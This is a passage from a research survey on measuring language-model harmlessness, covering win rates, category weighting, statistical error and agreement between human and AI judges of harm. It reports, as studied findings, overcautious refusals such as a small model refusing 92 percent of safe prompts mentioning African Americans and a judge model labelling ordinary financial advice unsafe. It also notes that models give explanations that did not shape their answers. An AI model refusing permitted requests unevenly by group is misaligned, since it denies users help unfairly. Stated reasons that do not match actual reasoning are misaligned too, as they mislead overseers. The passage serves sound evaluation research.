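*Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) provides the strongest theoretical support for win rates. Zhang and Ranganath prove that a form of win rate is the only evaluation that respects both people's preferences and how common each response is. They start with data in which someone chose between two responses to a prompt, and set two conditions for any score that evaluates a model against an opponent.

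The first condition is that, when there is only one prompt and each model always gives the same response, a model's score rises whenever a judge becomes more likely to prefer its response. Otherwise, a model could score well by giving responses that people dislike.

The second condition is that the score must be an average over prompts, the model's responses and the opponent's responses, weighted by how often each occurs. If a model refuses a dangerous request 99 times in 100 and answers it once, the refusals must have 99 percent of that request's weight. Accuracy on a fixed set of response pairs fails this condition because the model may almost never produce those responses.

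The proof builds up from the simplest case. The first condition determines the score for every combination of one prompt and two responses, and the second requires every other score to be a weighted average of those. The only possible result is:

Score = average of h(P(model's response beats opponent's response))

Here h is any function that always increases with the probability. If h leaves the probability unchanged, the score is the ordinary win rate. Other choices of h give more weight to differences in one part of the range, such as between 90 and 99 percent.

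This theorem covers evaluations based only on preference data, and it doesn't supply a safety threshold. Zhang and Ranganath acknowledge that other evaluations can draw on outside assumptions. A safe-or-unsafe label is such outside information, so the theorem doesn't make a harmless rate any less valid.

The score also depends on which opponent the evaluator chooses. If ties count as half a win, a model with a harmful rate of 20 percent scores 70 percent against an opponent with a rate of 60 percent, but 40.5 percent against one with a rate of 1 percent. The theorem gives no reason to treat either opponent as the right standard. The function h is not unique either, because adding 10 to every score would still satisfy both conditions.

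A developer may also have good reason to reject the second condition. To test whether a model will ever explain how to make a nerve agent, the developer might judge it by the worst of 1,000 responses rather than the average. That may be the right test of safety, even though the theorem rules it out as a measure based on preference data.

A model's win rate would equal its harmless rate if its opponent always gave Safe RLHF's imaginary response on the boundary between harmless and harmful, because the model would win exactly when its own response was harmless. But preferences alone can't identify that boundary, so somebody has to decide which responses are acceptable.

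Evaluators can label each response safe or unsafe as well as compare the two. In *Command A* (2025), a report on a language model for businesses, annotators saw two responses to each prompt and scored each one from 1 ("flawed") to 5 ("perfect") before comparing them. The scores measured general quality, but an evaluation of harmlessness could use the same procedure with a safe-or-unsafe label instead of a score.

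## How an even overall score can contain opposite results by category

Labelling each response safe or unsafe shows how often a model does harm, but not what kinds of harm it does. Harmlessness covers requests for racist jokes, phishing emails and self-harm plans, and a model can handle one type of request well and another badly. When researchers pool all the prompts into one win rate, a lead in one category can offset a deficit in another.

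### How the mix of prompts sets the score

If every prompt belongs to exactly one category, the overall win rate is an average of the category win rates, weighted by each category's share of the prompts:

Overall win rate = (share 1 × win rate 1) + (share 2 × win rate 2) + …

Suppose a researcher compares models A and B on four categories, and A's win rates are 70, 60, 40 and 30 percent. The last three columns show three possible mixes of prompts:

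| Category | A's win rate | Equal mix | First mix | Reversed mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 70% | 25% | 40% | 10% |
| Violence | 60% | 25% | 30% | 20% |
| Fraud | 40% | 25% | 20% | 30% |
| Self-harm | 30% | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| **Overall** | | **50%** | **57%** | **43%** |

The models and the judge are the same in all three columns, but A ties in the first, wins in the second and loses in the third, so the result depends on who chose the prompts. A reader who saw only the 50 percent win rate would think the models were interchangeable, although B is much safer for users at risk of self-harm.

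Dropping ties changes the weights again, because each category then counts in proportion to its decisive votes. Suppose the win rates above already exclude ties, every category has the same number of prompts, and the judge calls a tie in 90 percent of the hate and violence pairs but only half of the others. Despite the equal mix, fraud and self-harm then each supply five times as many decisive votes as hate or violence. Together they account for five sixths of the decisive votes, and A's overall win rate falls to 40 percent.

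The formula also fails if categories overlap, since the shares then add up to more than one. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, a 2026 paper on uncertainty in model rankings, analysed only the overall Chatbot Arena vote because Arena often puts one prompt in several categories.

### Evidence that results differ by category

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a single tendency to refuse harmful requests could explain 81 models' results on HarmBench, a set of harmful prompts. The test used 199 direct requests, 99 requests with added context and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The paper applied item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each prompt, then predicts which prompts each model will pass.

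Estimating three abilities for each model, one for each type of prompt, predicted held-out results better than estimating one. The prediction error (log-loss) fell from 0.322 for the best single-ability version to 0.258. Ability on direct requests correlated at 0.79 with ability on requests with context, but at only 0.45 with ability on copyright. Stewart and colleagues think this is because reproducing a protected text depends mostly on what a model has memorised, not on whether it recognises a dangerous request. Copyright makes up a quarter of the prompts, so two models with the same HarmBench score could differ considerably in how they handle dangerous requests. When the researchers left copyright out, separating the other two types improved the predictions only slightly.

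Important differences can lie in less obvious categories, such as language. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) examined about 89,000 Arena votes and found that roughly 70 percent of the decisive ones were cancelled out by opposite votes on the same two models. Cancellation alone doesn't prove that groups disagree, because it would also happen if every voter had the same 65 percent chance of preferring the better model. But when the researchers ranked the models separately for each language, the gaps between models became much wider than in randomly chosen groups of votes. Grok-4, one of the top five models overall, came last of 52 among votes in the Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hebrew. Splitting the votes by task, such as coding or creative writing, revealed much less. These votes concern general quality, but a harmlessness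 comparison split only by topic could also miss a large difference between languages.

### How Anthropic's prompts got their mix

Anthropic let the crowdworkers who wrote the prompts for its public harmlessness data decide what counted as harmful, hoping for more varied conversations. The mix of topics in that data, which many later studies have used, was therefore unplanned and reflects what occurred to the crowdworkers.

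Chehbouni and colleagues grouped the prompts by similarity and found ten main topics: racist language, offensive language, theft, other illegal activities, drugs, violence, sexual content, privacy, harmful pranks, and prompts irrelevant to harm. One worker asked whether time flows only forward and another what the model would write if it were eating alphabet soup, while others asked about bestiality and violent crime. Self-harm, misinformation and weapons are not among the ten topics, although the data may include some prompts about them.

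The mix of categories in the training data can also affect what a model learns. The words "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in Anthropic's harmlessness data than in its helpfulness data, while the reverse is true of "old" and "young." Chehbouni and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on both sets. It refused 92 percent of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans, but only 20 percent of those that mentioned older people. Removing every training prompt with any of 50 identity terms cut its refusals on a general set of safe prompts from 34 to 23 percent. The same change didn't help Pythia, another small model.

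The PaLM 2 experiment used these conversations too. If its test prompts had the same mix of topics, the 12-point lead for AI feedback is an average over the topics crowdworkers chose. A test with more prompts about self-harm or weapons could show a larger lead, a smaller one or none.

Other prompt sets have different mixes. In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) sorted ten earlier safety datasets into 44 topics and found more than three times as many prompts about fraud as about self-harm. Prompts from real conversations can be even more lopsided. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* drew 60 harmful prompts from chat logs to preserve the natural pattern. Of these, 44 fall into three of its 14 categories (hate, sexual content and child sexual exploitation), even though the researchers capped the number from any one category.

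Researchers who reuse a dataset usually inherit its mix of topics. In interviews for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), one practitioner described keeping only the prompts whose responses the classifier Llama Guard had labelled harmful. A filter like this favours topics on which the tested models were more likely to respond harmfully and the classifier was more likely to flag harm.

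Xie and colleagues wrote new prompts until each of their 44 topics had ten. Giving every topic an equal share makes the weighting explicit, but the weighting still depends on how finely someone divides the topics. Splitting fraud into five topics while leaving self-harm as one would give fraud five times the weight of self-harm.

No mix of prompts is right for every purpose. A developer who wants to know how often users will encounter harm needs prompts like the ones users send, while one looking for rare dangers needs far more prompts that test for them than users would send. If a study publishes its category win rates, readers can apply their own weights. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) weights voters instead of prompts, adjusting its results to match the US and UK censuses. The arithmetic is the same, and readers can inspect the choice of weights.

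### Why this is not Simpson's paradox

In the example with four categories, each model is better in at least one category, and the average hides this. In Simpson's paradox, one model can even lead in every category and still trail overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) gives a medical example that the statistician Edward Simpson published in 1951. Among men, 61 percent of treated patients recovered, compared with 57 percent of untreated patients. Among women, the rates were 44 and 40 percent. Yet overall, half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients recovered, because most of the treated patients were women, who recovered less often than men with or without treatment.

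With harmless rates, the lead can reverse completely:

| | Harmless on easy prompts | Harmless on hard prompts | Prompts the model faced | Overall harmless rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 70% | 20% easy, 80% hard | 75% |
| Model B | 90% | 60% | 80% easy, 20% hard | 84% |

A is safer on both kinds of prompt but looks worse overall because it was tested mostly on hard ones. If both models had been tested on an even mix, A would have led 82.5 percent to 75 percent.

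Model A can lead in every category and still trail overall only if the two models face different mixes of prompts. When both answer the same prompts, the overall gap is the average of A's leads in each category, weighted by the category's share of prompts, so it must be positive if every lead is positive. A head-to-head win rate can't reverse this way either, because both models answer every prompt and an average of category win rates above 50% can't fall below 50%. The reversal can happen when someone compares rates of harmless responses from two reports with different test sets, or when crowdworkers write their own attacks against one model at a time.

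Even when two models answer identical prompts, one model's overall Elo lead can be smaller than its lead in every category. Suppose A beats a baseline model 90 percent of the time in one category and 50 percent in another, while B beats it 50 percent of the time in the first and 10 percent in the second. A then leads B by 382 Elo points in each category. If the categories are equally large, A's overall win rate is 70 percent and B's is 30 percent, so A is still ahead, but by only 294 points. This happens because Elo uses the logarithm of the odds, which doesn't average across categories as a percentage does.

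Researchers sometimes use the term "Simpson's paradox" more loosely. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) applies it to a finding that training a model to be fairer on one attribute seemed to have no side effects overall, but made the model significantly less fair on disability, sexual orientation and physical appearance when the context was ambiguous. If the model answered the same questions before and after training, though, this is an ordinary case of an average hiding differences between categories. Matching the prompts can't prevent that, and only a breakdown by category reveals it.

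### How many comparisons a category needs

Breaking down the results makes each estimate less precise. Near an even score, the 95 percent margin of error is about 98 / √n percentage points, where n is the number of decisive pairs. The last column assumes that 85 percent of pairs are ties, as in the earlier example:

| Decisive pairs | Margin of error | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±3 points | about 6,700 |
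| 250 | ±6 points | about 1,700 |
| 50 | ±14 points | about 330 |

With 250 decisive pairs in each category, win rates of 70, 60, 40 and 30 percent all differ clearly from 50 percent. With 50 pairs in each, only 70 and 30 percent do. Showing that two categories differ from each other is harder, because both estimates contain error. With 50 pairs in each, the margin of error on the difference is about 20 points.

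Existing safety tests have small categories. HarmBench's seven subject areas have between 22 and 100 prompts, and each of SORRY-Bench's topics has ten. Even if no pair tied, ten comparisons would give a margin of about 31 points. The usual formula is also unreliable with so few comparisons. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that standard error bars are usually much too narrow for small tests and recommends alternatives, including Bayesian methods. For example, if A wins all ten comparisons, the standard formula based on the observed win rate gives a margin of zero. A Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every win rate as equally likely puts A's true rate between about 72 and 99.8 percent.

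### Chance findings and partial pooling

Testing many categories makes a false alarm likely. If two models are equally good in 14 categories and a researcher tests each one separately at the 5 percent level, there is a 51 percent chance that at least one will show a "significant" difference. With 44 categories, the chance is 90 percent. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent by the number of tests. For four categories with 250 decisive pairs each, this widens the margin of error from 6 to 8 points, so all four results in the worked example would still be significant.

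Stewart and colleagues tested whether OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same overall ability to refuse still differed on particular HarmBench prompts. To correct for testing many prompts, they simulated 5,000 sets of results with no such differences, recorded the largest difference that arose by chance in each set, and counted an observed difference only if it exceeded 95 percent of those maximums. Thirteen of the 398 prompts met this threshold. When the researchers matched models separately on direct requests, requests with context and copyright requests, only one prompt did. Most of the apparent differences on single prompts may therefore have come from combining the three types, although matching within a type can also hide real differences between developers.

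*Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) compared models' win rates in particular categories with their win rates elsewhere. One model won 95 percent of its algebra comparisons, and the difference from its win rate elsewhere was 5.43 times its standard error (a z-score of 5.43). That difference would remain significant even after a Bonferroni correction for 1,000 tests, which would require a z-score of about 4.06.

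Researchers should choose their categories before seeing the results, because anyone who chooses afterwards can almost always find a grouping that favours one model. In the extreme case, they could sort the prompts into those model A won and those model B won. A correction for multiple tests can't fix this, since nobody knows how many groupings the researcher considered. Categories found in the data can still be useful, but researchers should test them on new prompts.

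Partial pooling offers a compromise between one overall figure and many noisy ones. It moves each category's win rate towards the overall rate, and moves small categories furthest:

Pooled estimate = overall rate + k × (category rate − overall rate)

k = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here σ is the category's standard error, and τ, which researchers estimate from the data, measures how much the true win rates vary between categories. Suppose the overall rate is 50 percent, τ is 10 points, and A wins 64 percent of 50 decisive pairs in one category. The standard error is about 7 points, so k is about 0.67 and the estimate falls to 59 percent. With 250 pairs, k would be 0.91 and the estimate about 63 percent.

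With at least three categories, a suitable form of this adjustment gives a lower total squared error, on average, than estimating each category separately. But it can make an individual category's estimate worse. If a model really fails badly on one small category, partial pooling will make that failure look milder, which is a serious drawback in a safety test. Publishing the raw counts beside the pooled estimates lets readers see how far each estimate has moved.

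### Values that single comparisons cannot reveal

A breakdown by category can only recover information that the individual comparisons contain. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that some values do not show up in them. They model a person who has several priorities for how an automated system should decide and who answers questions about one case at a time. If what each priority favors in one case doesn't depend on what happens in other cases, and the person always gives a definite answer, the model reduces to a family that includes Bradley-Terry, and the comparisons contain enough information to find the system the person would want. The method can fail for priorities such as equality, which depend on the whole pattern of decisions.

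Suppose a system must give two identical goods to Ann or Ben, and a woman strongly wants them to get one each. She is asked who should get each good without being told who will get the other. Her wish for equality gives her as much reason to choose Ben as Ann, so if she also very slightly favours Ann, who is her sister, she will choose Ann both times. A system that learned from her answers would give Ann both goods, which is close to the worst result by the woman's own values.

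Flanigan and Si prove that when a priority balances out perfectly in this way, even unlimited answers can't reveal its weight, which could be anything from zero up to, but not including, the whole. The proof assumes that the learner doesn't know how noisy the person's answers are, and that the person gives equal consideration to every way the other cases might turn out. Less balanced priorities do affect the answers, but a standard method can misread them, for example by mistaking someone who wants Ann to get slightly more than half for someone who wants her to get everything. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to describe their priorities directly and using the descriptions to interpret their choices.

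They also simulated people who had to choose despite conflicting priorities. When these people settled hard cases by flipping a coin, following their top priority or favouring whoever resembled them, the estimated weights were off by 14 to 24 percent of the largest possible error. The resulting decisions were only slightly worse on average, but the worst single decision lost 17 to 39 percent of the value at stake. Letting the simulated people say they were undecided made learning much faster in most settings. Real people might overuse that option to avoid thinking, which the simulations didn't account for.

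The theorem is about what a learner can infer about one person, but judges comparing two models face a similar problem in any harmlessness category that involves equal treatment. A judge who sees GPT-2 refuse one safe question about African Americans may think the model is just overcautious. The unfairness appears only when someone compares its 92 percent refusal rate on such questions with its 20 percent rate on questions about older people. Evaluators can look for such patterns by sending each model prompts that differ only in the group they mention and comparing its refusal rates across groups.

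## Where human and AI judgements of harm differ by moral category

An even win rate between models trained on human and AI feedback can hide opposite results in different categories of harm. No published study appears to have trained models on human and AI labels for the same pairs of responses and then compared the models separately on self-harm, hate, fraud and other categories, so all the evidence on whether this happens is indirect.

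The closest experiments do not report results by kind of harm. In *Safer-Instruct* (2023), a model trained on AI-generated safety data gave safe responses more often than Beaver, a model of the same size trained entirely on human-annotated data. The paper reports separate results only for its three sets of prompts, and the two models learned from different prompts and responses as well as different labels. Kundu and colleagues tested reward models on 500 pairs for which four crowdworkers had independently agreed on the less harmful response. Their largest reward model trained on AI labels for certain behavioural traits did better than one trained on human harmlessness labels. But requiring four people to agree excluded contested pairs, where human and AI labellers are most likely to differ.

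### Why raw agreement misleads

Without a direct test, researchers can still compare how people and AI models judge the same material. They often report the percentage of verdicts that match, but this can be high simply because nearly every response gets the same label. Suppose two judges each call 95 percent of responses safe, choosing which ones at random. Both will say "safe" 90.25 percent of the time and "unsafe" 0.25 percent of the time, so they will agree on 90.5 percent of responses.

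Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two judges would agree if each kept the same mix of labels but assigned them at random. If the judges in the example agreed 92 percent of the time, kappa would be only 0.16. If each had called half the responses safe, chance agreement would be 50 percent, and the same 92 percent would give a kappa of 0.84.

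In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people labelled 1,050 prompts with their responses and agreed on 92.57 percent. One marked 161 as harmful and the other 103, so they would have agreed on about 78 percent by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.66. The gap between raw agreement and kappa can be larger. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), an AI judge matched human annotators on 78 to 87 percent of mental-health conversations, but kappa was 0.33 to 0.39. The 70 percent agreement between PaLM 2 Large and Anthropic's human harmlessness labels corresponds to a similar kappa, about 0.4, because chance agreement on a choice between two responses is 50 percent.

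Kappa can also mislead when one label is very rare, because a few disagreements can make it low even though the judges almost always agree. Some researchers therefore also report an adjusted version, PABAK, which for two labels is twice the raw agreement minus one. For the two people above, it was 0.85. But PABAK is only raw agreement rescaled, so a common label inflates it just as easily. Readers need both the raw agreement and kappa, and preferably the number of times each judge used each label.

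### Six AI judges and two kinds of harm

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* shows that agreement between AI judges can depend a lot on the kind of harm. GPT-4o-mini answered 56 requests about violence, extremism, self-harm and crime, and 300 requests for advice or decisions in regulated areas, such as whether to give someone a loan. The researchers then translated the requests and answers from English into French, Arabic, Farsi, Hindi and Telugu.

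The six judges were Claude Haiku 4.5, two Google models (Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 2.5 Flash), Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Cohere's Command A and GPT-4o-mini itself. Each answered six yes-or-no questions about every response. The table gives the English results, with Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement as kappa does but works for more than two judges.

| Question about the response | Violence: agreement | Violence: alpha | Regulated advice: agreement | Regulated advice: alpha |
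|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it safe? | 92% | 0.60 | 74% | −0.04 |
| Does it refuse? | 95% | 0.90 | 99.8% | 0.40 |
| Is it helpful? | 90% | 0.78 | 90% | 0.19 |
| Does it give enough warnings? | 81% | 0.52 | 82% | 0.13 |
| Does it explain its answer? | 77% | 0.52 | 77% | 0.54 |
| Does it handle cultural details well? | 54% | 0.03 | 85% | 0.19 |

The judges agreed about helpfulness 90 percent of the time on both kinds of request, but alpha was 0.78 for violence and 0.19 for regulated advice. Nearly all the regulated advice counted as helpful, so the judges would often have agreed about it by chance. Alpha was also low for refusals of regulated advice, but this is less worrying because GPT-4o-mini almost never refused and the judges almost always recognised that it hadn't.

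The judges agreed on whether regulated advice was safe slightly less often than chance would predict, with alpha just below zero in all six languages. Most of the disagreement came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which called most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give it. It matched the other judges only 45 percent of the time. The paper's averages imply that the other five agreed with one another on about 93 percent of responses.

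The judge that disagreed with the others may have followed the instructions best. The judging prompt listed advice in regulated areas, where bad guidance can have serious consequences, as an example of unsafe content, but the other judges mostly called such advice safe. Similarly, the judges tested by Alloula and colleagues kept to their own standard of safety when given a new one.

Agreement on violence may be high partly because the cases were easy to judge. GPT-4o-mini mostly refused those requests or gave standard disclaimers, and judges can recognise a refusal without weighing how much harm a response would do. The estimates are also imprecise because there were only 56 requests.

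A single judge could also be inconsistent. GPT-4o-mini predicted a credit score of 700 to 750 for a woman in Nairobi, in one sentence and without a warning. Gemini rated the response safe in English but unsafe when translated into Hindi. A human annotator agreed with the unsafe rating.

Apart from such spot checks, the study compared AI judges only with one another. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant compared them with people and found agreement below 60 percent on self-harm but up to 78 percent on child sexual abuse material. Both studies suggest the choice of AI labeller could matter more in some categories than in others. A developer who used Claude Haiku 4.5 to label financial advice would probably train a more cautious model than one who used GPT-4o-mini, although both would be using AI feedback. Specialised safety classifiers also differ by category. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), kappa between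 pairs of automated evaluators ranged from 0.47 to 0.66, and each evaluator was more sensitive to certain kinds of harm.

### What people and models consider wrong

Moral psychology offers another way to divide up harm. Moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and Brian Nosek set out in 2009, holds that people's moral intuitions rest on five basic concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Researchers later added liberty. In the United States, liberals tend to put more weight on care and fairness, while conservatives weigh the original five more equally.

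In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) asked 21 models to judge 116 short scenarios that an earlier study had tested on a representative sample of Americans. Each scenario describes someone breaking either one kind of moral rule or a social convention. In one scenario about care, a teenager chuckles at an amputee on the subway, and in one about loyalty, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. The models rated each act from 0 ("not at all wrong") to 4 ("extremely wrong").

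Models and people ranked the moral foundations in roughly the same order, but on average the models rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as more serious than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity as less serious. The gap was largest for loyalty, especially among OpenAI's models. Kirgis suggests that loyalty may often conflict with honesty, which developers deliberately train into models.

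In Kirgis's tests, newer and more capable models from most companies were further from the human average. This trend may not be general, since *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which larger models matched people's moral and political values more closely. The newest models Kirgis tested date from 2025, and his only human sample was published in 2015. He could not tell whether the differences came from the models' initial training text or from later training.

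A lower average rating for disloyalty would not necessarily change preference labels. A labeller that is equally lenient about every disloyal response would still pick the same winner between two disloyal responses. Its choice could change when the responses involve different values. For example, an employee might ask for help exposing a minor lie by his team. One response helps him, and the other urges him to stand by his colleagues. A labeller that cares more about honesty and less about loyalty would be more likely to choose the first.

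Harmlessness tests may contain few such conflicts. The ten topics that Chehbouni and colleagues found in Anthropic's prompts include violence, theft and racist language, but none is mainly about loyalty or authority. A model could therefore give those values less weight without losing many comparisons. The scenarios are also about how people behave, whereas harmlessness labels are about what a chatbot writes, and a labeller might apply different standards to the two.

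### How often people and models notice moral content

A judge can only weigh a moral concern it has noticed. *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick on more than 100,000 tweets, Reddit comments and news extracts. Nearly 700 people had already marked which of the five original moral foundations these texts expressed.

The annotators often disagreed, and Skorski and Landowska didn't treat the majority as correct. They used a Bayesian model that estimates how likely each text is to express a foundation and, at the same time, how often each annotator misses it or sees it where it isn't. Annotators whose labels prove more reliable get more weight. The researchers added each AI model as one more annotator and compared its error rates with those of the people:

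| | AI models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Missed moral content | 19.4% | 52.7% |
| False alarms | 16.1% | 10.1% |

People missed more than half of the moral content, while the AI models missed about a fifth but raised more false alarms. The difference in the share missed was largest for care, at 41 percentage points, and smallest for fairness, at 24. On tweets, Claude Sonnet 4 missed 7 percent of the content about care, compared with 50 percent for people, but raised false alarms on 36 percent of the tweets without any, compared with 7 percent for people.

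The models' positive labels can be as reliable as people's even though the models raise more false alarms. Suppose one text in ten expresses a given moral foundation. Among 1,000 texts, the models would find 81 of the 100 real cases and raise 145 false alarms, while people would find 47 and raise 91 false alarms. About 36 percent of the models' positive labels would be correct, compared with 34 percent of people's.

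The Bayesian model estimates both the true labels and these error rates from the same annotations, with no independent answer key. If people share a reluctance to label something moral, the model's estimates could count that reluctance as a failure to notice moral content. An outside expert reviewed posts in which the AI models had found much more moral content than people had, and agreed with the AI in most cases. But the posts were selected for that disagreement, so the review can't confirm the overall error rates.

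Noticing a moral concern is also different from judging harm. In one example, a Reddit comment urged someone to report a stolen cat to the police, and Claude marked it as expressing care, fairness and authority. A labeller this sensitive might notice a subtle insult that a hurried crowdworker missed, but it might also see a moral problem in a harmless request. The study doesn't show which would happen more often.

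### The same verdict for different reasons

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI verdicts and reasons on 500 items from ETHICS, a set of moral questions for testing language models. The items were split equally among everyday morality, duties, justice, overall welfare and character. Three people from a pool of five judged each item, and seven AI models answered the same questions.

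Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the human majority on 88 to 89 percent of items, with a kappa of about 0.85. Pairs of people also agreed on 88 percent, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because matching a majority is easier than matching an individual. With three annotators and two possible verdicts, 88 percent agreement between pairs implies that each person matched the majority about 94 percent of the time on average, though this figure is inflated because each person's own vote counts towards the majority.

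The overall figure also hid differences between domains. Two open models, Gemma 27B and the Slovenian GaMS 27B, matched the majority on 92 and 88 percent of everyday moral questions but only 73 percent of questions about justice. In one justice question, a truck seller said he deserved to have a satisfied customer recommend him. All the human annotators thought this was reasonable, but the three leading models and both Gemma models did not.

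People and models differed more in their reasons than in their verdicts. In one item, a driver is asked whether he was supposed to pay at a toll booth and replies, "No because I stole this car." Every person and every model rejected the excuse, but two of the three people said it was irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models said it was morally wrong. Across all the items about duties, people most often classified an excuse as "irrelevant" (38 percent), while the leading models chose "morally wrong" 57 percent of the time. People chose promise-keeping most often as a principle at stake in these items, and the models chose it much less.

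People also gave different reasons from one another. In the first two rows of the table, annotators could choose several principles, and the score is the number of principles both chose divided by the number either chose. The other rows give the share of matching answers. The human and AI column pools all the models.

| Type of reason | Two people | Person and AI | Two leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
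| Principles in everyday morality | 0.420 | 0.350 | 0.687 |
| Principles in questions about duties | 0.265 | 0.235 | 0.478 |
| Classification of an excuse | 0.632 | 0.537 | 0.767 |
| Reason in questions about justice | 0.727 | 0.648 | 0.760 |

A person's judgements overlapped with a model's only slightly less than with another person's, so most of the mismatch would remain if another person replaced the AI. But the leading models were more similar to one another than people were, and they differed from people in the same direction. When many people label a dataset, some of their leanings cancel out. A single AI labeller applies the same leaning to every pair, and adding a second model from another company may not offset it much.

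A preference label records only which response won, so a labeller with an unusual reason for rejecting the driver's excuse produces the same training data as everyone else. Reasons matter if they lead to different verdicts on other items, as may have happened with the truck seller. The models' stated reasons are also uncertain evidence, because a model can give a plausible explanation that did not influence its answer. All five annotators had a Central European background, so a more varied group might have disagreed more.

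### How much people differ from one another

"Human feedback" usually means labels from a group of people who disagree. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected safety ratings for 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. They removed careless raters, which left 104 people from varied backgrounds who had each rated every conversation. A rater counted a conversation as unsafe by answering "yes" to any of 16 questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation, politics or policy breaches.

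The crowd's majority verdict differed from that of in-house safety experts on 34 percent of the conversations. On 30 percent, the experts said unsafe and the crowd said safe, and on the other 4 percent it was the reverse. Replacing the crowd with experts would therefore raise the share of unsafe verdicts by 26 percentage points, even though both are human judgements. The gap might be smaller on ordinary conversations, since the ones in this sample were chosen to be difficult.

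*Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024) found that GPT-4's safety ratings of the DICES conversations correlated more strongly with the average human rating (0.59) than the median rater's did (0.51). This supports using GPT-4 to predict average opinion, but an average leaves out minority views. Movva and colleagues concluded that they would need larger datasets to tell whether GPT-4 matched some demographic groups better than others.

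Human raters sometimes disagree for reasons other than values. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that some DICES raters misread the task and judged the whole conversation instead of the chatbot's last response, so two raters with identical values could disagree because one was reacting to the user's words. Other disagreements are about degree. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators had a kappa of 0.55 on prompts selected for being hard to classify, but when they disagreed, they were usually one step apart on a four-point scale of harm.

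Disagreement between people and AI in a category is hard to interpret without knowing how much people disagree with one another in that category. A kappa of 0.5 between people and AI would suggest a serious difference if people reached 0.8 with one another, but not if they reached only 0.5. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) reports both kinds of agreement for safety judgements in 12 South Asian languages. GPT-4o's kappa with people averaged 0.64 across categories such as caste discrimination, religious hate and health misinformation. People's kappa with one another was 0.67 overall, so any average difference specific to AI is probably small, although the average could obscure a gap in one category.

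Such figures are rare in work on training. According to a review cited in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), most major papers on RLHF don't report how well their annotators agreed. Even the main paper on DICES, a dataset with separate ratings for each kind of harm, analyses only the overall ratings. Anyone could use the published data to calculate human disagreement for each kind of harm, then have current AI models rate the same conversations for comparison.

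### Whether different labels produce different behaviour

Even a real difference between human and AI labels might not show up in a model trained on them. *Value Drifts* (2025) followed a small Llama 3 model's stances on abortion and three other topics. The model first learned to imitate example answers, then trained on preferences from either UltraFeedback, which has AI labels, or Anthropic's human-labelled data. Neither dataset moved the stances much under any of the three training methods tested.

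This is the closest thing to a test of whether a labeller's values pass to the model. It suggests that the example answers can matter more than the source of the preference labels. But the two datasets also contain different prompts, and perhaps neither had enough pairs on these topics to change the model's answers. A stance on abortion is also different from a tendency to help with fraud, so the result may not apply to both.

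Preference labels can change what a model refuses. Chehbouni and colleagues trained three small models on Anthropic's helpfulness data alone, and the models refused at most 1 percent of unsafe prompts. With the harmlessness data added, they refused 44 to 62 percent. A disagreement between human and AI labellers about which requests deserve a refusal is therefore more likely to affect the finished model than a difference in their general moral outlook.

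Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, tested whether the choice of human labellers matters. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate a chatbot's responses to prompts about gender, then trained separate copies of seven models on ratings from different groups. Men rated the responses as 18 percent less toxic than women did. Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 percentage points lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 points higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives'. Each difference appeared in only one of these two qualities, whereas both qualities might have shifted together if each group had passed on a whole moral outlook.

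How researchers combined the ratings had a larger effect than the raters' gender. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity by 24.2 points, while training on the majority vote reduced it by 15.8. The extra training examples from using every rating probably don't explain the gap, because averaging the ratings for each response reduced toxicity by almost as much (22.9 points). An average keeps some of the difference between a narrow split and a unanimous verdict, which a majority vote discards. Similarly, the AI labels in the PaLM 2 experiment came with probabilities and the human labels did not, so some of AI feedback's lead could have come from the form of the labels rather than from better judgement about harm.

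Ali and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score the finished models, so the results may also reflect that judge's preferences. Most tests have too few prompts per category to detect a similar shift of 3.5 to 4.9 points from switching between human and AI labellers.

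## How weighting failures by severity can reverse a ranking

Win rates split by category still count every failure equally. A model loses one comparison to a harmless response whether it makes a slightly rude joke about a user's spelling or gives a user dangerous help with a weapon. A model that fails less often than another but does more damage when it fails can look safer by win rate.

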